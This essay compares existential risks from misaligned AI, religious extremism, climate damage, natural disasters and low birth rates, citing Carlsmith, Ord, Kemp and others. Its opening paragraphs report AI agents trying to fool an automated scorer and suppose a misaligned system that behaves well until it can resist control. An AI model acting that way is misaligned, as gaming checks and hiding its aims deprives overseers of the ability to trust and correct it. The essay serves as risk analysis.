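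Carlsmith had already allowed for this kind of correction, which is one reason his estimate was 5% and not much higher. He thought it could fail because it depends on every serious competitor being careful, and a company that spends more on safety, or accepts a less capable model, can lose ground to one that does not. A misaligned system might also keep behaving well until it had a good chance of resisting successfully. Cotra fears that the events of July may have been the last clear warning, since the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer and could have hidden far more if they had been trying to fool people.

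Growiec and Prettner go further and argue that there is no room for trial and error, because humanity must align an AI before it can take control. This is true of the first system powerful enough to take control, but developers can make mistakes with weaker systems and learn from them, as they did in July. The disagreement is about whether those lessons will hold for a much more capable system. Correction should work fairly well if dangerous behaviour appears early and changes gradually, but experience with earlier models will be a poor guide if a system becomes able to hide its aims at about the time it becomes able to act on them.

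A few people question whether losing power to AI would be so bad, since more intelligent systems might discover better values or lead good lives of their own. Carlsmith gave this little weight because he saw no reason to expect intelligence to lead to goodness. He thought humanity might one day choose to share power with AI, but he objected to people being forced into it by systems they had failed to control.

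### Why AI ranks near the top

AI misalignment ranks high in many specialist lists partly because it could happen soon, whereas depopulation would take many centuries to end humanity even if birth rates never recovered. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that people could build sufficiently powerful AI by 2070, and most of the recent forecasts for when AI will match professionals give earlier dates.

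Misaligned AI could also hunt down survivors or keep them from rebuilding an independent civilisation, whereas a nuclear war or volcanic eruption does not respond to what survivors do.

Humanity's long survival limits how high the risk from natural disasters can plausibly be, but we have no comparable record for misaligned AI. Sceptics who think the AI risk is negligible must therefore argue from theory too, though the missing record does not make the risk high.

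Even a low estimate of the risk from AI can place it above nuclear war, environmental damage and natural dangers combined. The 1% at the bottom of Carlsmith's range is more than three times Ord's total for those dangers, and it covers a shorter period. Someone who accepts Ord's figures for them would need a very low estimate for AI, such as Fodor's, to rank it below them combined.

Growiec and Prettner argue that AI safety should be a priority even if the probability of extinction is low, because the loss would be so great. In most versions of their economic model, a planner acting for all of humanity would pay a great deal to reduce a small risk, and might give up the most powerful AI if some risk of extinction remained. The result can reverse if greater wealth makes people better off without limit, because the possible gains are then large enough to justify the risk. The model therefore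 supports spending money to reduce the risk, but it does not estimate how likely extinction is.

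## How religious extremism could threaten civilisation

Religious extremists act on beliefs they openly hold, whereas a misaligned AI would have aims that nobody intended. They could endanger civilisation in four ways. A group that wants the world to end could acquire weapons capable of killing vast numbers of people. Extremists could take over a country that has nuclear weapons. A movement could suppress science, which is the harm Musk has named. Rulers with an absolute doctrine could establish a permanent tyranny.

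Ordinary terrorism kills far too few people to threaten civilisation. Terrorists killed 5,582 people in 2025, 28% fewer than the year before, according to the Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global terrorism falls to a decade low but Western fatalities surge* (2026), which summarises the newest Global Terrorism Index. Forecasters define a global catastrophe as one that kills more than 800 million people within five years, nearly 30,000 times as many as terrorists would kill in that time at the 2025 rate. The index also includes attacks with no religious motive. Human Progress reports that Islamic State and its affiliates, the deadliest organisation, carried out just under 17% of all attacks.

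But an average year is a poor guide to the worst case, because a few events cause most deaths from mass violence. In *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, David Althaus and his co-authors counted 116 atrocities since 1800 that each killed more than 100,000 people. The ten worst account for 68% of the 266 million deaths. Totalitarian governments caused about 60% of the deaths from mass violence in their data, so the threat from extremists depends largely on whether they could gain a government's power to kill.

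### Who would want to end the world

In *Agential Risks*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2016) complained that researchers had studied dangerous technologies closely but largely ignored the people who might use them. Suppose everyone had a button that would kill all of humanity. Anyone who pressed it on purpose would have to want everybody else dead and be willing to die. That rules out most governments and terrorists. Al-Qaeda wants to change humanity, not destroy it, and even suicide bombers want their own group to survive.

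Someone who wanted to cripple civilisation permanently without killing everyone would not have to be suicidal, so more people might attempt it. Torres also thinks far more people could cause a catastrophe by accident than would cause one deliberately.

Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) point out in *Existential Terrorism* that among 8 billion people there are almost certainly a few who would kill everyone if they could. One person would find this much harder than a group would, and a group needs a shared belief, which religion could provide. If one person in a million wanted humanity dead, there would be about 8,000 of them, but most would never meet. A doctrine can bring such people together and recruit others who would never have had the idea themselves.

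Kallenborn and Ackerman describe three beliefs that could motivate such a group. The first, found in extreme versions of most major religions and in many cults, is that a corrupt world must be destroyed to make way for a better one. Most people who expect an apocalypse are content to wait for it, but the dangerous ones believe they have to start it. The second belief is that humanity is a disease from which nature must be saved. The third is that ending all life would be a kindness because it would end all suffering, though no known violent group has adopted this view.

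### What Aum Shinrikyo could not do

Shoko Asahara, the leader of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, taught that the cult must bring about the coming apocalypse, from which he would emerge as a new Christ. After the cult failed to win seats in Japan's parliament, it turned to violence and sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, as well as a machine to cause earthquakes.

Estimates of Aum's wealth range from tens of millions of dollars to about $1 billion, and some of its scientists had studied at leading Japanese universities, but its biological programme failed. In 1990 members sprayed a toxin from trucks near the parliament, the Imperial Palace and American bases, but it was harmless and nobody noticed, according to The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo’s legacy of toxic terror*. When they released anthrax over a neighbourhood in 1993, some pets and birds died but no people were hurt.

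The cult had more success with chemical weapons. On 20 March 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. Asahara hoped the attack would set off an apocalyptic war.

*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011), the main study of Aum's weapons programmes, draws on interviews with cult members, some of them on death row. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, said at its launch that a trained chemist can follow a recipe, whereas growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel" (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). A group cannot quickly buy that skill, especially if secrecy prevents it from advertising for staff or asking outsiders for advice. Nobody noticed Aum's first attempts, so it had about three years to learn from its mistakes without police interference, but it still did not succeed.

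But Aum is only one case, and NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* notes that there are few others to learn from. A group with one more experienced microbiologist might have done much more harm. Genetic engineering has also become cheaper and easier since the 1990s, though Kallenborn and Ackerman report that experts disagree about how much this helps terrorists. They conclude that terrorism could in theory cause existential harm but is extremely unlikely to do so in the near to medium term.

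They also consider indirect harm, which would take much less skill. Terrorists could sabotage a defence against another danger, such as a mission to deflect an asteroid, or cause so much disruption that governments neglect larger threats. Either would be existential only if another catastrophe was already on its way.

### Whether AI can supply the missing skill

If Aum lacked practical skill, an AI that could teach it would make the next such group more dangerous. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI could teach such skill to people with little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, 153 participants worked without human guidance on five tasks resembling the steps needed to build a virus, using a harmless one. About half, chosen at random, could use leading AI models as well as the internet, while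 the rest could use only the internet.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks and usually got further before failing. Hong and colleagues combined all the results and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any AI model, which fits Danzig's point about hands-on skill.

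The trial does not rule out a substantial benefit from AI. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. Because so few did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It also used models from mid-2025, and newer ones are more capable. On the other hand, participants had a fully equipped laboratory, which terrorists would have to set up in secret. An AI industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, helped fund the trial and advised on its design but had no authority over the trial.

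The trial also tested beginners, who are the wrong comparison for a group like Aum. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts gain more from AI because they can spot its mistakes and know what to ask next. The trial is fairly good evidence that mid-2025 AI could not turn most beginners into virologists within eight weeks, but much weaker evidence about what a rich cult with several biologists could do now.

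### Extremists with a nuclear arsenal

Extremists who took over a nuclear-armed state would not need to build a weapon. Althaus and colleagues count only three authoritarian states that are clearly governed by fanatical ideologies: Iran, Afghanistan and North Korea. Together they have about 2% of the world's population and 0.5% of its economic output. Only North Korea is known to have nuclear weapons, and its official ideology is secular.

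Pakistan is a more obvious concern because it has a nuclear arsenal and active religious militants. In 2025 it ranked for the first time as the country most affected by terrorism, with 1,139 deaths. But seizing warheads guarded by an army is much harder than killing people in markets and police stations. Militants would probably have to win over much of the army or overthrow the government. Althaus and colleagues note that fanatics have often come to power through coups and revolutions, as in Iran in 1979.

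Nuclear deterrence depends on leaders who fear retaliation and are willing to bargain. If leaders on both sides consider a holy site beyond compromise, they may be unable to reach a deal over it, and those who believe God is on their side may overestimate their chances in a war. Islamic State wasted resources defending Dabiq, a Syrian town of little military value, because a prophecy named it as the site of a final battle. This is good evidence that doctrine can override strategy, though such decisions also make extremists easier to defeat.

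Extremists who govern a country also have more to lose than a cult does. Torres excludes most states from the actors that would press a doomsday button, because those states value their own survival. Even if extremists captured an arsenal, they might therefore never use it.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that extremists have a 5% chance of capturing a large arsenal this century, and that capturing one would lead to a full-scale nuclear war 20% of the time. Ord gave such a war a 2% chance of permanently ending humanity's potential. Multiplying the three gives an existential risk of 0.02%, a fifth of Ord's figure for nuclear war from all causes. The chance of a global catastrophe would be much higher, at up to 1%.

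### Suppressing science

Musk worries that extremism could hold back science, and there are already national examples of this. The Taliban have barred Afghan girls from secondary school and women from university. Secular regimes have done similar damage. Althaus and colleagues argue that Nazi Germany's nuclear programme failed partly because the Nazis rejected relativity and quantum mechanics as "Jewish physics". Many of the scientists the Nazis drove out then worked for Germany's enemies.

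A regime that suppresses science tends to fall behind countries that do not. It may still protect the research it needs for weapons, as the Soviet Union did, or steal technology from abroad. It could therefore be dangerous despite falling behind, but it would not stop research elsewhere.

Charles Jones's model of ideas gives a rough estimate of the loss. With the values used earlier and a constant population, knowledge grows to 1.59 times today's level in a century. If extremists ended all research in countries with a quarter of the world's researchers, knowledge would reach 1.48 times today's level, 7% less. Stopping progress altogether would take a permanent tyranny over nearly every country that does research.

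### Growth through births

Extremists might gain power without conquering other countries if their numbers grew fast enough. In *Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth?* (2010), Eric Kaufmann argued that strict religious groups will make up a growing share of the population because they have more children than moderate or secular people and keep most of them in the faith. Their advantage increases as birth rates fall among other groups.

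A religious group's growth depends heavily on how many of its children leave. About 85% of Amish children join the church as adults. If Amish women have six children each, each generation of members would be 6 × 0.85 ÷ 2.07 = 2.5 times the size of the one before. Larger and less isolated groups grow much less, if at all. In a 2014 Pew survey, about 65% of Americans raised as evangelical Protestants still belonged to that tradition, and evangelical women had about 2.3 children. That gives 2.3 × 0.65 ÷ 2.07 = 0.72, so without converts the group would shrink by more than a quarter each generation. Kaufmann's argument is strong for small communities that live apart, but much weaker for mass movements.

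Strict religion can also grow without extremism growing. The Amish are pacifists, and nothing about a large family makes its members violent. But the Amish usually leave school at about 14, so a world with many more of them would probably produce fewer scientists. That is close to the harm Musk fears, but it would take centuries, and Amish growth would ease the population decline he also fears.

### A tyranny that never ends

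In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan considered how tyranny could become permanent. He argued that totalitarian regimes have weakened partly because later leaders believed in the cause less than the founders did and people could see better lives abroad. Under a world government, people would have no other countries to compare with their own, and technology might let rulers live longer or choose more loyal successors.

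Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. He lowered this to 0.1% if the number of countries does not decrease, and raised it to 25% if only one remains. His estimate covers both secular and religious regimes, and a period ten times as long as Ord's. It also depends much more on whether the world unites under one government than on that government's ideology.

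History gives some support to his concern about a world with no outside powers. Althaus and colleagues point out that Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, while foreign armies removed the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge. A world government would have no foreign enemies to remove it.

Advanced AI could make such a regime last by watching everyone and replacing soldiers or officials who might disobey. Solving misalignment would not help if the AI obeyed a fanatic. Althaus and colleagues think the worst futures may come from this kind of misuse, not from misaligned AI. But they think fanatics are more likely to lose than to take over the world, because they make enemies easily, reject useful evidence and start from a weak position, with liberal democracies controlling about 75% of the world's economic output. These disadvantages take time to have an effect, so they would matter less if fanatics soon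 gained control of very powerful AI.

### Whether religion makes a difference

Althaus and colleagues define fanaticism by absolute certainty, a division of humanity into good and evil, and a willingness to use any means. In their judgement, it was a major cause of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800. One was the Taiping Rebellion in China, in which followers of a self-proclaimed messiah fought a holy war that killed more than 20 million people. Fanaticism can also be secular, as it was in the movements led by Hitler, Stalin and Mao.

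Their survey evidence does not point to religion in particular either. They asked people in six countries whether humanity should create a hell, if none existed, to punish evil people forever. They counted only those who agreed, chose "forever" in a separate question and thought at least 1% of humanity deserved it. The share was 11–14% in Britain, the United States and Pakistan, and 19–25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. Most people in Britain and China are not religious, yet Britain's result was like Pakistan's and China's was like Saudi Arabia's. The survey was not representative, only 1,084 of its 3,082 participants met the inclusion criteria, and people may answer such strange questions carelessly.

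Religion may still add to the danger. A prophecy can make the end of the world seem desirable, and the promise of an afterlife can make death less of a deterrent. Scripture also lasts longer than any leader, which could ease the problem of succession that Caplan described, although believers often split over how to interpret it. These concerns apply to particular doctrines, and most religious people hold none that call for violence.

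The broader idea of fanaticism has problems too. One reader of *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* raised the Indonesian massacres of 1965–66, which killed between 500,000 and 1 million people with encouragement from Western powers. A co-author replied that fanatical anti-communism had driven them. That may be true, but if people call any ideology fanatical once it leads to mass murder, fanaticism is linked to atrocity by definition. Another reader argued that the Mongol conquests needed little ideology, only a large advantage in power.

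Althaus and colleagues estimate, mostly from surveys about support for violence, that 500 million to 1 billion people could count as fanatics. Even if fanatics had committed every terrorist killing in 2025, the lower estimate would imply about one death for every 90,000 fanatics. People who hold violent opinions rarely act on them, and fanatics have done most of their killing when they controlled a state.

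### Why specialists and the public rank it differently

Specialists usually sort threats by weapon or hazard, while the public often sorts them by who is behind them. Ord lists engineered pandemics and nuclear war, but a terrorist could cause such a pandemic and a theocracy could start a nuclear war. Pew asks about terrorism without specifying a weapon, and large majorities call it a major threat. The World Economic Forum uses both methods, and its top five risks for 2026, as the World Academy of Art and Science lists them, include armed conflict between states but not terrorism.

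In *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, Torres (2023) compares a peaceful species with many weapons that could destroy it to a warlike species with only one. A list of weapons would make the peaceful species look more dangerous. A list of hostile groups can also mislead, because it leaves out people who cause disasters without meaning to. Torres recommends combining the study of people who want a catastrophe with Luke Kemp's work on who would be most responsible if one happened.

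Religious extremism could rank much higher in Ord's table if risks were sorted by who is responsible for them. If religious groups accounted for a tenth of his 3.3% risk from engineered pandemics, their share would be 0.33%, slightly more than his figures for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage combined. With James Fodor's estimate for pandemics, a tenth would be only 0.00002%. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of the religious share, and any risk assigned to extremism would have to be subtracted from the figure for pandemics to avoid counting it twice.

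## How environmental damage could end a civilisation

Climate damage is a by-product of things people want, such as electricity, transport and food. Burning coal, oil and gas adds carbon dioxide to the air, where it traps heat. Much of it stays there for centuries, so temperatures keep rising until people stop adding more than they remove.

### How much warming to expect

Greenhouse gas emissions in 2025 were equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, about the same as in 2024, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), which covers the UN Environment Programme's (UNEP) latest Emissions Gap Report. Warming rises roughly in proportion to the total carbon dioxide emitted. UNEP estimates that five more years of carbon dioxide emissions at today's rate, about 200 billion tonnes, would add around 0.1°C, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target*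 (2026).

The world has warmed by roughly 1.4°C since pre-industrial times, according to Daily Sabah's *UN warns world on course for 2.6 C warming this century*. Another 74 years at today's rate would add about 1.5°C, bringing the total to 2.9°C in 2100. This total is close to UNEP's projection for current policies. The table compares UNEP's figures with those in Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), an independent assessment of governments' policies.

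| Assumption | UNEP, October 2026 | Climate Action Tracker, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Current policies continue | 2.8°C | 2.7°C |
| Countries meet their pledges for 2030 and 2035 | 2.6°C | 2.6°C |
| Countries also meet their long-term targets | 2.1°C | 2.1°C |

Warming could exceed these figures. In UNEP's 2025 report, 2.8°C was the level that warming had a 66% chance of staying below (Tandon and Keating, 2025, *UNEP*). If UNEP used the same convention in 2026, warming has about a one in three chance of exceeding 2.8°C. The Polish outlet GeekWeek's *ONZ bije na alarm. Ziemia osiągnie punkt bez powrotu w tym stuleciu* (2026) reports a 10% chance of exceeding 3.4°C.

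Part of the uncertainty is how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) cites the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC)'s best estimate of 3°C of warming for each doubling of the concentration, with a likely range of 2.5°C to 4°C. It also gives an 18% chance that the true figure is above 4.5°C, which looks too high. If the likely range holds two-thirds of the probability and the rest is split evenly on either side, the chance of exceeding even 4°C is about 17%.

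The climate outlook is much better than in 2015, when policies pointed to just below 4°C of warming, according to Tandon and Keating. This fits Ord's judgement that climate risk has fallen. But Climate Action Tracker finds that progress has essentially stalled for five years, and under current policies temperatures would still be rising in 2100.

### From failed harvests to failed states

Kemp and colleagues expect most deaths from extreme climate change to come from famine, extreme weather, conflict and diseases spread by insects and other carriers. Heat directly damages the main cereal crops. They cite an estimate that, at 2°C of warming, there is a 7% chance each year that the four leading maize regions would all lose more than 10% of their harvest. At 4°C, the chance is 86%.

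Grain stores can cover one bad year more easily than two. If each year's chance is independent, two bad years in a row would begin about once in 200 years at 2°C, but in roughly three years out of four at 4°C. Losses that frequent would amount to a permanent fall in yields, and farmers would respond by planting other crops or moving north. The underlying study, by Michelle Tigchelaar and colleagues in 2018, did not include new heat-tolerant varieties. It also found that the four countries supply 87% of maize exports, which Kemp and colleagues misstate as 87% of all maize. Most maize is used in the country where it is grown, so the danger is greatest for countries that depend on imports.

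Heat could also drive people from their homes. About 30 million people now live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C, mainly in the Sahara and on the Gulf coast. Kemp and colleagues project that around 2 billion will by 2070. That is a high estimate, because their scenario reaches 2.8°C of warming some 30 years earlier than UNEP expects and assumes fast population growth, which recent birth figures make less likely. Many of the people facing such heat would also stay and adapt, or be too poor to leave.

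The link between hunger or displacement and war is harder to establish. Kemp and colleagues say that the relationship between climate and conflict is complicated, and that concern is strongest in places that already have ethnic conflict. They find a striking overlap between the hottest future regions and today's most fragile states, and their map also marks the capitals of nuclear powers. A drought could make an existing dispute over rivers between India and Pakistan harder to settle, though it would not by itself make them fight.

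Collapse would probably begin in one region and spread. If several harvests failed, exporters might ban sales abroad to protect their own people, and governments that depend on imports could fall. Their creditors would then lose money, and neighbouring countries would have to cope with refugees while food was already short. Kemp and colleagues compare this to the financial crisis of 2007–2008, which spread through links between banks. Smaller climate shifts contributed to the fall of some earlier societies, but they could not ship grain across oceans. Modern trade protects against local harvest failures, but it can spread the effects of a large one when most exports come from a few countries.

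### Why extinction is a separate claim

The most extreme scenario is a runaway greenhouse effect, which, unlike the damage described above, could make the whole planet uninhabitable. Many scientists think one dried out Venus. Warmer oceans put more water vapour into the air, and the vapour traps more heat. A hotter planet normally sheds more heat to space, which limits the warming. But an atmosphere full of water vapour cannot shed more than about 280 watts per square metre, however hot the surface gets. A planet that absorbs more sunlight than that keeps heating until its oceans boil away.

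Colin Goldblatt and Andrew Watson concluded in *The Runaway Greenhouse* (2012) that adding carbon dioxide probably could not start a runaway greenhouse effect, even in principle. They did not rule out a much hotter but stable climate, because clouds in very warm, wet air are poorly understood. Kemp and colleagues cite simulations in which low ocean clouds suddenly break up at around 1,200 parts per million of carbon dioxide, adding about 8°C of warming. That concentration is nearly three times today's and well above where current policies lead this century.

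Past climates are also somewhat reassuring about extinction. By the 22nd century, the worst IPCC scenarios would bring back temperatures last seen about 50 million years ago, when mammals were thriving. This suggests that some people could live near the poles in a world far hotter than any current projection for 2100. It is weak evidence about whether civilisation would survive, because civilisation depends on wheat harvests and coastal cities, and those mammals did not.

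Kemp and colleagues ask whether warming could cause extinction but do not estimate how likely it is. They consider it more plausible that warming would lead to permanent ruin indirectly, since survivors of a nuclear war might recover in a stable climate but fail in one where harvests are already unreliable. This makes climate change a risk factor, and Ord rated that role as at least as important as its direct existential risk, which he put at 1 in 1,000.

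### Are the worst cases under-studied?

Kemp and colleagues argue that researchers neglect warming of 3°C or more. They report that IPCC assessments give it less attention than its probability warrants, partly because governments set targets of 1.5°C and 2°C and partly because climate scientists try not to sound alarmist. They want the IPCC to write a special report on catastrophic climate change.

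Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr and Justin Ritchie disagreed in a reply, *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated* (2022). They argued that research already relies too heavily on extreme scenarios, especially RCP8.5, in which emissions keep rising throughout the century. Kemp's team answered that catastrophic risks are neglected, plausible and safe to study.

Both sides have a point because they are counting different things. Many studies use RCP8.5 to project temperatures or crop yields, but few examine whether those changes could lead to mass death or state failure. Kemp and colleagues cite a review of 2,143 papers on climate and health, of which only 9% discussed extreme effects or knock-on crises such as famine and war. Burgess and colleagues have a stronger case on emissions. Kemp's team defended RCP8.5 partly because it matched past emissions best, but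 current policies now put future emissions well below it.

In January 2025 Britain's Institute and Faculty of Actuaries and the University of Exeter published *Planetary Solvency*, which assesses environmental risk as an insurer would, by considering how bad the damage could be. It warns that the world economy could lose half its output between 2070 and 2090. Its most severe category combines at least 3°C of warming by 2050 with more than 4 billion deaths.

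The actuaries' death figures are thresholds on a scale of severity, not modelled estimates of how many people 3°C would kill. The date is also far earlier than current projections suggest. Tandon and Keating report that UNEP put the chance of passing even 2°C by 2050 at between 21% and 33%.

The actuaries' case against economic models is stronger than the case for their own estimate of a 50% loss. The economist William Nordhaus's widely used model puts the damage from 3°C of warming at only 2% to 3% of world output, but it leaves out events such as a food crisis leading to war, which amounts to assuming they do no harm. The 50% estimate also assumes a great deal about such events, so neither figure is a sound basis for ranking warming against other threats.

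### What crossing a planetary boundary means

Climate change is one of nine environmental processes that Johan Rockström and his colleagues have tracked since 2009. For each, they set a planetary boundary, a limit meant to keep the Earth close to the stable conditions in which farming and cities developed. The *Planetary Health Check 2025*, from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, found that humanity had crossed seven:

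- climate change
- loss of living species and the functions they perform
- clearing of land
- changes to fresh water
- excess nitrogen and phosphorus, mostly from fertiliser
- synthetic chemicals and plastics
- acidification of the oceans, the latest addition

Only damage to the ozone layer and air pollution by fine particles remained within their limits.

Crossing a boundary means that the risk of serious and possibly irreversible change is rising. It doesn't mark the start of collapse or an exact tipping point, because researchers deliberately set each limit at the cautious end of the range of uncertainty. The climate boundary is 350 parts per million of carbon dioxide, which the world passed in the late 1980s. World population has since grown by about 3 billion, and people live longer on average. This shows that a civilisation can continue for decades after crossing a boundary, but not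 that the boundary is wrong, because ice sheets and oceans respond slowly.

The planetary boundary for species loss is among the most disputed. The ecologists José Montoya, Ian Donohue and Stuart Pimm argued in 2018 that there is no good evidence of a single global tipping point for biodiversity. Ecosystems usually fail locally, as when a fishery collapses or a cleared forest dries out.

Local failures could still combine into a larger one. About a million species face extinction, according to a 2019 assessment by IPBES, the UN-backed panel on biodiversity. Losing them would not necessarily cause starvation, even if they included every pollinator. Around three-quarters of leading crop types benefit from animal pollination, but the largest staples, such as wheat, rice and maize, do not need it. Losing all pollinators would directly cut total crop production by about 5% to 8%. Diets would be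 much worse and some people would go hungry, but farming would continue.

Boundaries also affect one another, and this may be the greater danger. Climate Action Tracker warns that 1.5°C of warming combined with continued deforestation could turn much of the Amazon into something like savannah. The lost trees would release more carbon, adding to the warming.

### Asteroids and supervolcanoes

Some environmental disasters have natural causes. A large asteroid impact or volcanic eruption would do much of its damage by throwing dust or sulphur high into the atmosphere, dimming the sunlight and ruining harvests around the world.

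In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance that an asteroid between 1 and 10 kilometres across hits the Earth in the next century at 1 in 120,000. For a larger asteroid, like the one that killed most dinosaurs, he put it at less than 1 in 150 million. The chances are low partly because astronomers have found nearly all the large asteroids that come near the Earth and know that none is on course to hit it.

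Volcanoes are a more serious concern. An eruption on the scale Ord considered has about a 1 in 200 chance per century, but smaller ones can also cause famine. Michael Cassidy and Lara Mani, writing in *Nature* in 2022, put the chance of a magnitude 7 eruption this century at 1 in 6. The last eruption of that size, at Tambora in Indonesia in 1815, brought frost and failed crops to Europe and North America the following summer. The cooling from an eruption wears off within a few years, far sooner than warming caused by carbon dioxide.

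### Whether fewer people would cool the planet

A shrinking population would probably do little to limit global warming. *Is Less Really More?* (2025), by Mark Budolfson, Michael Geruso, Kevin Kuruc, Dean Spears and Sangita Vyas, compares a world whose population shrinks, as they expect, with one whose population keeps growing for two more centuries. The projected temperatures in 2200 differ by less than 0.1°C, even though the populations differ by billions.

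Lower birth rates would do little to limit warming because they take generations to change the size of the population much, and by then each person should be emitting far less. If the world emits 20 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year late this century, half of today's amount, a population 10% smaller would emit 2 billion tonnes less a year. At UNEP's rate of 0.1°C of warming per 200 billion tonnes, it would take a century to avoid 0.1°C.

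Budolfson and his co-authors add that a more populous world might even end up cooler if it could afford to remove carbon dioxide on a large scale. This is speculative, since nobody has yet shown that removal can work at the necessary scale. The main result is more secure because it follows from how slowly populations change, though it would weaken if emissions per person stopped falling. The finding only partly supports Musk's view, because it removes one argument for depopulation but does not show that depopulation is more dangerous than warming.

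### Is population collapse the bigger risk?

Musk is wrong to rank population collapse above warming as a threat this century, because warming is already killing people, while world population will probably keep growing for at least another 30 years. The World Health Organization has projected about 250,000 extra deaths a year from climate change between 2030 and 2050, or about 5 million in total. Climate Action Tracker attributes more than 50,000 deaths in Europe in the summer of 2026 to climate change, though some of those people might have died in a cooler summer too.

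Low birth rates cause no deaths comparable to those from environmental damage. They may affect more people, but mainly by straining pensions and care. Governments can reform those systems, but they cannot restore a flooded island.

Warming is also physically harder to reverse than population decline, which can stop within decades if enough people choose to have more children. Tandon and Keating report that undoing each 0.1°C of warming would mean removing about 220 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, or five years of global emissions. Going from 2.8°C back to 1.5°C would therefore require removing 65 years' worth. Even then, some losses would be permanent on any human timescale. Kemp and colleagues cite modelling in which the West Antarctic ice sheet starts an irreversible retreat at around 2°C and does not regrow when temperatures fall.

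Musk's argument is stronger when it compares how far people have managed to change warming and birth rates. In ten years, governments and engineers brought projected warming down by more than a degree, and clean power met all the growth in electricity demand in 2025. But no country whose lifetime fertility fell clearly below replacement has yet raised it back to that level. If birth rates stayed low for many centuries, the human population would shrink to almost nothing, whereas warming should level off once net emissions stop.

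His ranking is therefore defensible only over several centuries, and only if no group anywhere sustains larger families. Even then, warming would come first, and the smaller population of later centuries would have to live in the warmer climate.

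## Putting slow and sudden threats on one scale

A misaligned AI could end human control within a few years, whereas low birth rates would take many centuries to empty the world. Which ranks higher depends on what the ranking measures.

Low birth rates score almost zero on a scale that measures the chance of extinction before 2100, because even the UN's low-birth scenario leaves 7 billion people alive that year. They score near the top if the scale instead measures the chance that the trend occurs at all. Michael Geruso writes in *Depopulation and Longtermism* that no future is more likely than one in which people worldwide have too few children to replace their own generation. Warming is even more certain because it has already begun, but nobody knows whether an AI will ever take control or extremists will ever capture a nuclear arsenal.

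The chance of extinction by 2100 leaves out every later century, and the chance that a trend occurs leaves out how much harm it would do. Measuring a threat's effect on the very long future avoids both problems, but the result then depends on what happens in the meantime.

### "The most probable extinction risk around"

In *Debate*, the philosopher Richard Chappell (2025) called fertility below replacement "perhaps the simplest and most probable extinction risk around". One reader objected that, for humanity to die out, today's trends would have to continue long after depopulation had transformed the society that produced them. Chappell replied that low fertility is the only danger now on course to cause extinction, and that uncertainty about future trends is no reason to dismiss it.

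We can infer little about eventual extinction from today's birth rate, because the decline would take so long. At 1.66 children per woman, a population of 10 billion would take about 65 generations to fall below 5,000. Suppose, for illustration, that each generation has a 10% chance of starting a lasting recovery. The chance of no recovery in 65 generations is then 0.9^65, or about 0.1%. If each generation has only a 1% chance, the chance of no recovery rises to 52%.

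The risk of extinction through low births exceeds the 10% that Ord gives AI this century only if the chance of recovery is below about 3.5% per generation. At 1.2 children per woman, the fall takes only 26 generations and the limit rises to about 8.5%. Records of low fertility cover barely one generation of mothers, so they can't show whether the true chance of recovery is 1% or 10%. Chappell's claim could be right, but nobody has the evidence to call low births the most probable risk.

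Commenters also disagreed about what might cause a recovery. One suggested that housing would be cheaper if there were fewer people, so people could afford more children. A colleague of Geruso and Spears replied that people in richer places and periods have had fewer children, and that most childless people the colleague knew would not want a baby even if an artificial womb made one free. The first commenter then withdrew the housing point, because people tend to leave declining regions for places with good jobs, where homes stay expensive.

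In *Defusing the Depopulation Bomb*, Dave Karpf accuses Geruso and Spears of dismissing the possibility that later generations will want different things. The accusation is unfair to their earlier chapter, which cites a 10% chance of a reversal. But he is right that preferences about family size could change a great deal over several centuries, as they have over the past two.

Chappell accepted that groups with large families are the biggest problem for the argument that low birth rates could cause literal extinction. He added that if only illiberal and anti-scientific groups kept having many children, the disappearance of every other culture could itself greatly damage humanity's prospects. This is close to Musk's worry about the survival of cultures. Losing those cultures would be an existential catastrophe only if the surviving groups never changed, which is a lot to assume of groups that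 had grown to fill the world.

### A longer period of danger

Geruso and Spears worry less about extinction. They warn that "depopulation could win the race" against the technology that might bring abundance. People might then have to live for longer with dangers that better technology would have removed.

An illustrative example shows how much this could matter. Suppose other dangers carry a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, and stagnation prolongs the dangerous period by 300 years. The chance of surviving the extra years is:

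0.999^300 ≈ 0.74

Humanity's chance of reaching safety therefore falls by about 26%, whatever it would otherwise have been. This example supports treating depopulation as a risk factor, because low birth rates kill nobody in it and the whole loss comes from dangers such as war and pandemics.

The result depends heavily on both assumptions. The table gives the fall in the chance of survival for other values.

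| Yearly risk from other dangers | 100 extra years | 300 extra years | 1,000 extra years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (about 1% a century, MacAskill's estimate) | 1% | 3% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 26% | 63% |
| 0.18% (1 in 6 a century, Ord's estimate) | 17% | 42% | 84% |

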